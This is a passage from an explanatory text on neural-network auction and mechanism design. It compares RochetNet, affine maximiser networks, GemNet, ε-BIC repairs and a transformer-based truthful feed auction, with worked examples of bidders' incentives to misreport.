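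The 0.001 is interim regret, because Ana doesn't know Ben's report. If she did, she could report a value of 1 whenever she would win anyway and collect a larger bonus at no risk. Expected ex post regret is therefore about d/3, or 0.015. A designer who used RegretNet's measure and required regret of at most 0.001 would limit d to 0.003, and bidders who don't know each other's reports would then overbid by only 0.003.

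Even a small ex post regret doesn't generally limit how far a bidder's best report is from the truth. If the toy seller from the section on training charges 0.1% of the report, a buyer with a value of 0.8 does best by reporting 0, which saves only 0.0008. In a certified auction with one bidder and two items, Curry and colleagues found that the best lies were often far from the truth, although no profile they plotted had regret above 0.014.

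Welfare and revenue figures for learned mechanisms usually assume honest reports, so they can be wrong even when regret is tiny. If both bidders in the example overbid by 0.045, the bidder with the higher value still wins, so welfare stays at 0.667. But the higher reports raise the price, so the seller's revenue is 0.329 instead of the 0.289 it would be with honest bidders.

If only Ana overbids, she sometimes wins when Ben values the painting more, which lowers welfare by about 0.001. Ben also pays more whenever he wins, and in total he loses about 0.021, roughly 20 times what Ana gains.

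Welfare can fall much further if many types are nearly indifferent between honesty and a lie. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0, 0.8 or 1, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The best price for the seller is 0.8. Suppose also that a trained network mistakenly pays 0.001 to anyone who reports 0. A buyer with a value of 0.8 gains nothing by buying, so it reports 0 and collects the 0.001. Average regret is only 0.0004, yet welfare falls from 0.72 to 0.40 and sales revenue halves. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the price were 0.5, the same error would affect only buyers with values between 0.5 and 0.501, and the loss would be negligible.

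Designers can test for this by recomputing welfare and revenue as if agents told the best lies the search found. The result is only a first approximation, because agents may then respond to each other's lies, as the traders did in the bilateral trade example.

### Whether agents bother with small gains

The main defence of small regret is that finding a profitable lie takes effort. In the overbidding example, Ana needs to know roughly how Ben's reports are distributed to profit, and she has little room for error. If she overbids by x, she gains d × x − x²/2, which is negative once x is more than 2d. With d at 0.045, overbidding by 0.1 leaves her worse off than bidding honestly. A bidder who isn't sure of the size or direction of the best lie may reasonably tell the truth.

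Exact incentive compatibility (IC) also guarantees less in practice than in theory. Balcan and colleagues note that a truthful auction can stop being truthful if bidders have to spend effort to learn their own values, if they are averse to risk, or if the seller uses their bids to set the terms of later auctions. Many real markets use mechanisms in which bidders can gain by misreporting, partly because the rules are easier to explain. In the late 2010s, several large exchanges for display advertising switched to first-price auctions because advertisers believed these were more transparent.

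According to Balcan and colleagues, Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish argued in 2018 that a mechanism keeps much of the simplicity and robustness of an exactly truthful one if honesty is nearly optimal in large markets. Uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the same price, meet this standard, but auctions in which winners pay their own bids do not.

The defence is weaker in repeated auctions, because a bidder can work out a lie once and use it many times. If items are worth up to $1 each, a gain of 0.001 is a tenth of a cent, but over a million auctions it adds up to $1,000. Bidding software can also run the same kind of search the designer ran.

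Agents also differ in how well they can lie. Curry and colleagues cite Boston's school-choice system, in which parents ranked schools. Some parents misreported their preferences to get better places and others did not, so the city replaced the system with a strategyproof one for fairness. The case shows that a mechanism can favour people who know how to lie, as the second-price auction with a bonus does when Ana overbids and Ben is honest. It doesn't show whether people ignore small gains, because a place at a better school is a large one.

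## Networks that are truthful by construction, and repairs after training

A designer can avoid relying on a misreport search by restricting the network to rules under which no participant can gain by misreporting. Training then optimises revenue or welfare, with no regret term in the loss. The drawback is a narrower set of rules or extra work after training.

### A menu for one buyer

Suppose a seller offers Ana the three options below. She values the painting at 0.7 and a drawing at 0.2.

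| Option | Price | Value to Ana | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painting | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Painting and drawing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ana reports her two values, and the seller's program gives her the option with the highest utility according to her report. If she is honest, she gets the painting and a utility of 0.2. If she claims that the drawing is worth 0.4, she gets both items and a utility of 0.1. If she claims that the painting is worth only 0.4, she gets nothing. Her report selects an option but can't change any price, so an honest report always selects the best option for her. The option of getting nothing for free ensures individual rationality (IR). Ben, who values the painting at 0.4 and the drawing at 0.3, gets nothing and pays nothing.

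With one buyer, every truthful rule is equivalent to a menu that lists each outcome the rule can produce and its price. A buyer who reports honestly must already get their favourite entry, since otherwise they could gain by lying.

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, is a trainable menu. Its parameters are the options themselves, each with a list of probabilities αₖ of getting the items and a price βₖ. The buyer's utility is

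u(v) = max{0, max over k of (αₖ · v − βₖ)}.

Training maximises the average price of the chosen option. The exact maximum is hard to train with, because a small price change rarely changes which option a buyer picks. During training, RochetNet therefore replaces it with a softmax, after multiplying the utilities by a scale factor. With a factor of 5, Ana takes the three options above with probabilities of about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31. With a factor of 100, she takes the painting almost every time. After training, RochetNet uses the exact maximum again, so the rule is exactly truthful.

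MenuNet, which Weiran Shen, Pingzhong Tang and Song Zuo published in 2019, is similar in practice. According to the 2025 survey by Curry and colleagues, its designers focus on the price of each outcome instead of the buyer's utility. Both teams proved that some of their learned menus were optimal. Training works better with many more options than the final menu uses, and *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) partly explains why.

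### Affine maximisers: VCG with adjustable weights

Separate menus don't work for two bidders who may both choose the same painting. Affine maximiser auctions avoid this problem by choosing one allocation for everyone. They give each bidder i a weight wᵢ and each allocation A a bonus λ(A), usually called a boost, and pick the allocation A* with the highest score:

score(A) = Σ over i of wᵢ × vᵢ(A) + λ(A).

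Bidder k pays

pₖ = (1/wₖ) × [max over A of (score(A) − wₖ × vₖ(A)) − (score(A*) − wₖ × vₖ(A*))].

With weights of 1 and no boosts, this is VCG. A boost of 0.5 for keeping the painting turns it into Myerson's auction with a minimum price of 0.5. Without the boost, if Ben had a weight of 2, he would win with a value of 0.5 against Ana's 0.8 and pay 0.8/2 = 0.4.

The auction is truthful for the same reason VCG is. Bidder k's utility is the score divided by wₖ, minus a term that k's report doesn't affect, so the auction maximises k's utility when k reports honestly. This holds for any weights and boosts that don't depend on the bids. With a single buyer, the auction is a RochetNet menu in which each option's price is the negative of its boost.

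The number of possible allocations grows quickly, reaching 4¹⁰, or about a million, with three bidders and ten items. Michael Curry, Tuomas Sandholm and John Dickerson therefore trained a limited list of allocations, including lotteries, along with the weights and boosts. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMenuNet, a transformer that computes the allocations, weights and boosts from descriptions of the bidders and items. The network does not take the bids as input, so the auction stays truthful.

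With three bidders, ten items and values between 0 and 1, AMenuNet earned 5.590, more than separate Myerson auctions (5.314), the directly trained lotteries (5.345) and RegretNet (5.541), which isn't exactly truthful. With five bidders and five items, the directly trained lotteries earned 2.853, less than VCG's 3.332. VCG is an affine maximiser, so that method fell well short of the best auction in its class. The boosts matter most in AMenuNet. Fixing them at zero lowered revenue by 3% to 55% across six settings, while fixing the weights at 1 never lowered it by more than about 7%.

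Affine maximisers are only some of the truthful auctions. A 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts shows that they are the only truthful mechanisms if agents can have any value for any of three or more outcomes. But bidders usually care only about what they receive themselves, which makes other truthful auctions possible. When a single item is sold without lotteries, an affine maximiser can't lower the winner's price as a rival's report rises, so Sun and colleagues added a separate charge for correlated values.

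### GemNet: menus that depend on rivals' bids

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) returns to one menu per bidder but lets each menu depend on the other bidders' reports. In principle, this form can represent every dominant-strategy truthful auction. However, the bidders may together choose more of an item than is available.

Suppose the network charges Ana and Ben each 95% of the other's report for the painting. If Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.78, Ana's price is 0.741 and Ben's is 0.76, so both would buy it. The seller can't fix this by cancelling Ana's purchase whenever Ben also buys, because Ana could then report 0.9, raise Ben's price to 0.855 and stop him from buying.

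GemNet therefore replaces the regret penalty with a penalty for selling too much. Each bidder has a network that takes only the rivals' reports and outputs 300 options, or 1,000 for larger auctions, including a free empty one. The loss is

−revenue + λ × Σ over items of max{0, (total probability promised for the item) − (1 − s)},

averaged over profiles, where s is a small safety margin. There is no misreport search, and λ rises during training until overselling is rare.

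After training, an integer program changes prices to remove the remaining conflicts. In the example, if Ben reports 0.78, he buys whenever 95% of Ana's report is below 0.78, that is, whenever she reports less than 0.821. The program therefore raises Ana's price from 0.741 to 0.821. If her value is 0.8, she now declines and Ben buys. If it is 0.83, she buys and Ben declines his price of 0.789. Ana's new price still depends only on Ben's report, so reporting truthfully remains her best choice.

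In general, the program works on a grid of value profiles. For each combination of rivals' values on the grid, it finds the smallest total price change that makes bidder i prefer an option compatible with the rivals' choices, at every grid value i could have. A solution always exists, because the program can raise prices until bidder i chooses nothing. It then moves on to the next bidder, using the menus it has already adjusted.

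To cover values between grid points, the program makes the chosen option better than every other by a margin. GemNet also limits how fast the network's outputs can change, so that no bidder's choice changes within a grid cell. For a grid spacing of ε, GemNet's margin is ε plus terms for changes in the network's outputs.

This margin is too small to guarantee the result for bidders who add up the values of three or more items. Each item's value can change by up to ε/2 between a grid point and the edge of its cell, so the value of a bundle of m items can change by up to mε/2. With two items that is ε, which the margin covers, but with ten items it is 5ε. The seller might then still promise the same item twice at some profiles. A larger margin can restore the guarantee, but it reduces revenue.

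### Revenue and computing cost compared

The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the first four rows, a bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of its values for the individual items. The penalty-trained column shows whichever of RegretNet and RegretFormer did better.

| Bidders and items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | Penalty-trained network | Its measured regret |
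|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2 and 5 | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3 and 5 | 2.500 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |
| 2 and 10, each bidder wants one item | Not given | Not given | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 | 0.0049 |

GemNet's revenue was 1% to 12% higher than AMenuNet's. It was 0.2% to 5% lower than that of the penalty-trained networks, except with three bidders and five items, where the penalty-trained network earned less revenue than separate Myerson auctions and had probably trained badly.

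GemNet's own figure in that row is also surprising. With three bidders and ten items, running GemNet's five-item auction separately on each half of the items would earn about 6.25, while AMenuNet earned 5.59 and RegretNet 5.54. Either those two networks fell far short or GemNet's figure is too high. The paper's text also gives 0.898 for the first row and 1.655 for the third, so differences of one or two percent mean little.

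Wang and colleagues also tested the one setting with several bidders and several items whose optimum is known, where each value can take only two levels. GemNet came within 0.02% of the optimum in all seven cases. In one case, two bidders value each of two items at 7 with probability 0.7 and at 3 otherwise. GemNet earned the optimal 12.74 and AMenuNet only 10.29. A posted price of 7 per item also earns 12.74, because each item sells with probability 0.91. An affine maximiser can copy this by giving every unsold item a boost just under 7, so AMenuNet's 19% shortfall came from its training, not from a limit of affine maximisers. The paper's figure of 10.92 for separate Myerson auctions is also too low, and matches the revenue from a price of 6.

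GemNet trains quickly because it doesn't search for misreports. Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for an auction with three bidders and two items, while RegretNet needed about 11 hours for a smaller auction with one bidder and two items. GemNet's price adjustment is much slower. With two bidders, two items and 100 grid values per item, it requires solving 10,000 integer programs, which would take about three years one after another at the average time of 9,771 seconds each.

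Several shortcuts reduce this to about an hour. The method skips grid points where nothing is oversold, which leaves 3,527 programs. In those, it keeps most of the choices that are already compatible, allows only price increases so that options nobody wants drop out, and uses a coarser grid where the network changes slowly. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. With three bidders and five items, each bidder's two rivals have ten values in total, so even a grid of five levels per value would give almost ten million programs per bidder.

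In 2025, Curry and colleagues still described GemNet as the state of the art. Kong and colleagues list later work that extends truthful menus to auctions with very many possible bundles and that uses neural networks to certify upper limits on revenue.

### Repairing a nearly truthful mechanism

A designer can also train with a penalty and remove the remaining regret afterwards. With one item, truthfulness requires only that a bidder's chance of winning never falls as its report rises. Suppose a trained network gives a bidder no chance below a report of 0.5, a 60% chance from 0.5 to 0.7, a 55% chance from 0.7 to 0.8, and a certain win above that. A bidder with a value of 0.75 might gain by reporting 0.6. Raising the 55% to 60% repairs the allocation, and Myerson's formula then sets the payments. The result is another three-option menu: no chance for no payment, a 60% chance for 0.6 × 0.5 =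 0.30, and a certain win for 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* applies this kind of repair to RegretNet, using integer programming to check and correct the allocation. The allocation network must be very small, but the payment network can be any size because the designer discards it after training.

With several items, the known repairs produce Bayesian IC. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, start with a mechanism in which no type of any agent can expect to gain more than ε by lying. Their method compares the deals that the agent's different types receive and repeats two steps:

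1. If a group of types would each weakly prefer the next one's deal, going round in a circle, and at least one strictly prefers it, rotate the deals. Suppose two equally likely types get the drawing at 0.4 and the painting at 0.55, and each would rather have the other's deal. Swapping them makes both types better off and leaves revenue unchanged.
2. If a type still envies a cheaper deal, lower its price. Any type that would then envy the lower price gets the same reduction.

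The repair never lowers welfare, and it preserves IR. It reduces revenue by at most ε times the total number of types across agents, and in some cases any repair that preserves welfare must lose revenue of that order. With two bidders, two items and five possible values per item, each bidder has 25 types. If ε is 0.001, the bound on the loss is 0.05, about 6% of RegretNet's revenue in the comparable auction with continuous values. With 100 values per item, each bidder has 10,000 types and the bound is 20, far more than the auction could earn.

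Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*, avoid this dependence on the number of types when agents can stay out. For each agent, their mechanism draws random types from the agent's distribution and matches the agent to one of them, which then takes part in the agent's place. The matching lets the agent receive a deal it would otherwise have lied to get. For values between 0 and 1 and n agents, revenue falls by at most the order of n√ε. With two bidders and an ε of 0.001, that is about 0.06 times an unstated constant. The mechanism needs only samples of types, but it can reduce welfare.

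Neither bound applies directly to RegretNet, which limits average regret rather than the regret of every type. Conitzer and colleagues proved that their repair still works if all types are equally likely, but that it can fail otherwise, even with one agent.

For example, suppose a seller has a painting and a sketch, and each buyer wants only one item. Of all buyers, 99.8% value only the painting, at 1, and pay 1. Another 0.1% value only the sketch, at 0.1, and pay 0.1. The last 0.1% are collectors, who value the painting at 1 and the sketch at 0.9, and pay 1 for the painting. A collector could gain 0.8 by claiming to want only the sketch, so average regret is 0.0008. To remove this incentive without lowering welfare, the seller must still give collectors the painting but charge them at most 0.2. Everyone who wants the painting would then claim to be a collector, so revenue would fall from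 about 1 to 0.2. Selling collectors the sketch instead would barely reduce revenue, but it would lower welfare by 0.0001.

These repairs do not produce dominant-strategy IC either. Conitzer and colleagues give a nearly Bayesian-IC mechanism that earns far more revenue than any dominant-strategy mechanism can. Wang and colleagues knew of no general method for turning low expected ex post regret into exact dominant-strategy IC.

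### Truthful auctions for generated feeds

In a social media feed, clicks on an advertisement depend on what surrounds it. An advertisement for boots, for instance, may get more clicks just below a friend's hiking post. This makes truthfulness harder to ensure, because a higher bid might move the advertisement up the page but away from the post that brought it clicks.

Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (October 2026), in *MIRT*, presented an exactly truthful auction for feeds that uses a transformer. The transformer generates a set of candidate feeds without seeing the bids. The auction picks the candidate with the highest total reported value, counting both advertisements and ordinary posts, and charges VCG payments calculated over the same candidates. This is an affine maximiser with equal weights, in which the value of the ordinary posts acts as the boost.

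The candidates have to work well as a set, so the training reward is the welfare of the best candidate in the set, averaged over eight random bid profiles. Suppose Ana's shop and Ben's shop are equally likely to be the higher bidder for the best position. Two feeds with Ana's shop on top suit only half the cases, but one feed with each shop on top covers them all.

The tests used 24-slot feeds with six advertisements chosen from ten, which allows about 10²⁶ feeds. The table compares MIRT with random and simple hand-made candidate sets, and with adapted versions of CGA and NGA, two earlier transformer auctions that use a regret penalty.

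| Mechanism | Exactly truthful | Welfare | Advertisers' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random feeds | Yes | 27.15 | 2.05 |
| 32 feeds ranked by quality | Yes | 30.71 | 1.44 |
| MIRT, 32 feeds | Yes | 32.06 | 2.23 |
| MIRT, 256 feeds | Yes | 32.52 | 2.76 |
| CGA | No | 31.08 | 3.26 |
| NGA | No | 31.09 | 2.50 |

With 256 feeds, MIRT had higher welfare than CGA and NGA for every distribution of bids and every model of how surrounding posts affect clicks. In CGA and NGA, advertisers could gain more than 10% of their utility by misreporting. Elahi and colleagues say a stronger penalty would have lowered the performance of CGA and NGA further, but acknowledge that other settings might have worked better.

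These tests used only synthetic users, posts and bids, although three of the five authors work at Meta. There is little evidence of field use for learned mechanisms in general. Curry and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used very general automated design to run an important real market. Their closest example is Yahoo, which raised revenue by millions of dollars by tuning one parameter of its advertising auctions. Duan and colleagues note that industry widely uses auctions that take public information about bidders and items into account, and their examples include a neural auction for e-commerce advertising.

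### Differentiating through the equilibrium

A designer can also give up truthfulness and instead predict how agents will behave. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (March 2026), Thoma, Piliouras and Marris trained one network to set the payoffs of a game and used a second, already trained network to predict the equilibrium. The designer's loss depends on the predicted behaviour, and its gradient passes back through the second network, whose parameters stay fixed, to update the first.

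This requires an equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs, but Nash equilibria can appear and disappear abruptly. Thoma and colleagues therefore use correlated equilibria, in which a mediator can coordinate the players, and allow each player to gain up to a small ε by deviating. Among these, they select the most random equilibrium (the one with maximum entropy), which is unique.

The tolerance matters even with a single player. Suppose action A pays δ more than action B. With no tolerance, the player never chooses B if δ is positive, however small, so a slightly larger bonus for A has no effect. With a tolerance of 0.01, the probability of B is at most 0.01/δ. The most random choice allowed is therefore to play B half the time if δ is 0.02, a quarter of the time if it is 0.04 and a tenth of the time if it is 0.1. Behaviour now changes gradually with the bonus, and training can use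 that change to adjust the bonus.

Thoma and colleagues applied the method to team contracts, scheduling jobs on machines, and finding payoffs that produce a given equilibrium. For each task, a single network handled games with 2 to 16 actions per player. Players in these games have no private types, but Thoma and colleagues say the method could extend to communication equilibria, the solution concept for games in which a mediator collects private reports. The main risk is that real players settle on a different equilibrium from the predicted one.

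### Where a penalty is still necessary

A regret penalty is unnecessary for one buyer, or for several bidders if the designer accepts an affine maximiser. For larger auctions with several items, where GemNet's price adjustment becomes too slow, a penalty is still the most flexible way to look for more revenue than affine maximisers earn. Curry and colleagues expect that designing an architecture without the adjustment step would require a theoretical breakthrough in describing truthful mechanisms.

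All these constructions for several bidders also assume that agents can pay and that utility is value minus payment. Neither assumption holds when agents divide GPU time for free, and the second fails for bidders with private budgets. A network that recommends actions has to deter disobedience as well as lying, and a menu of outcomes doesn't deter disobedience.

In other problems, the requirements conflict, so some penalty must remain. Bilateral trade can't be efficient, truthful, voluntary and self-financing all at once, and matching can't be both stable and truthful for everyone. Building truthfulness into the network moves the penalty to another requirement, as when Tacchetti and colleagues penalised deficits and Sun and colleagues penalised bidders' losses from taking part.
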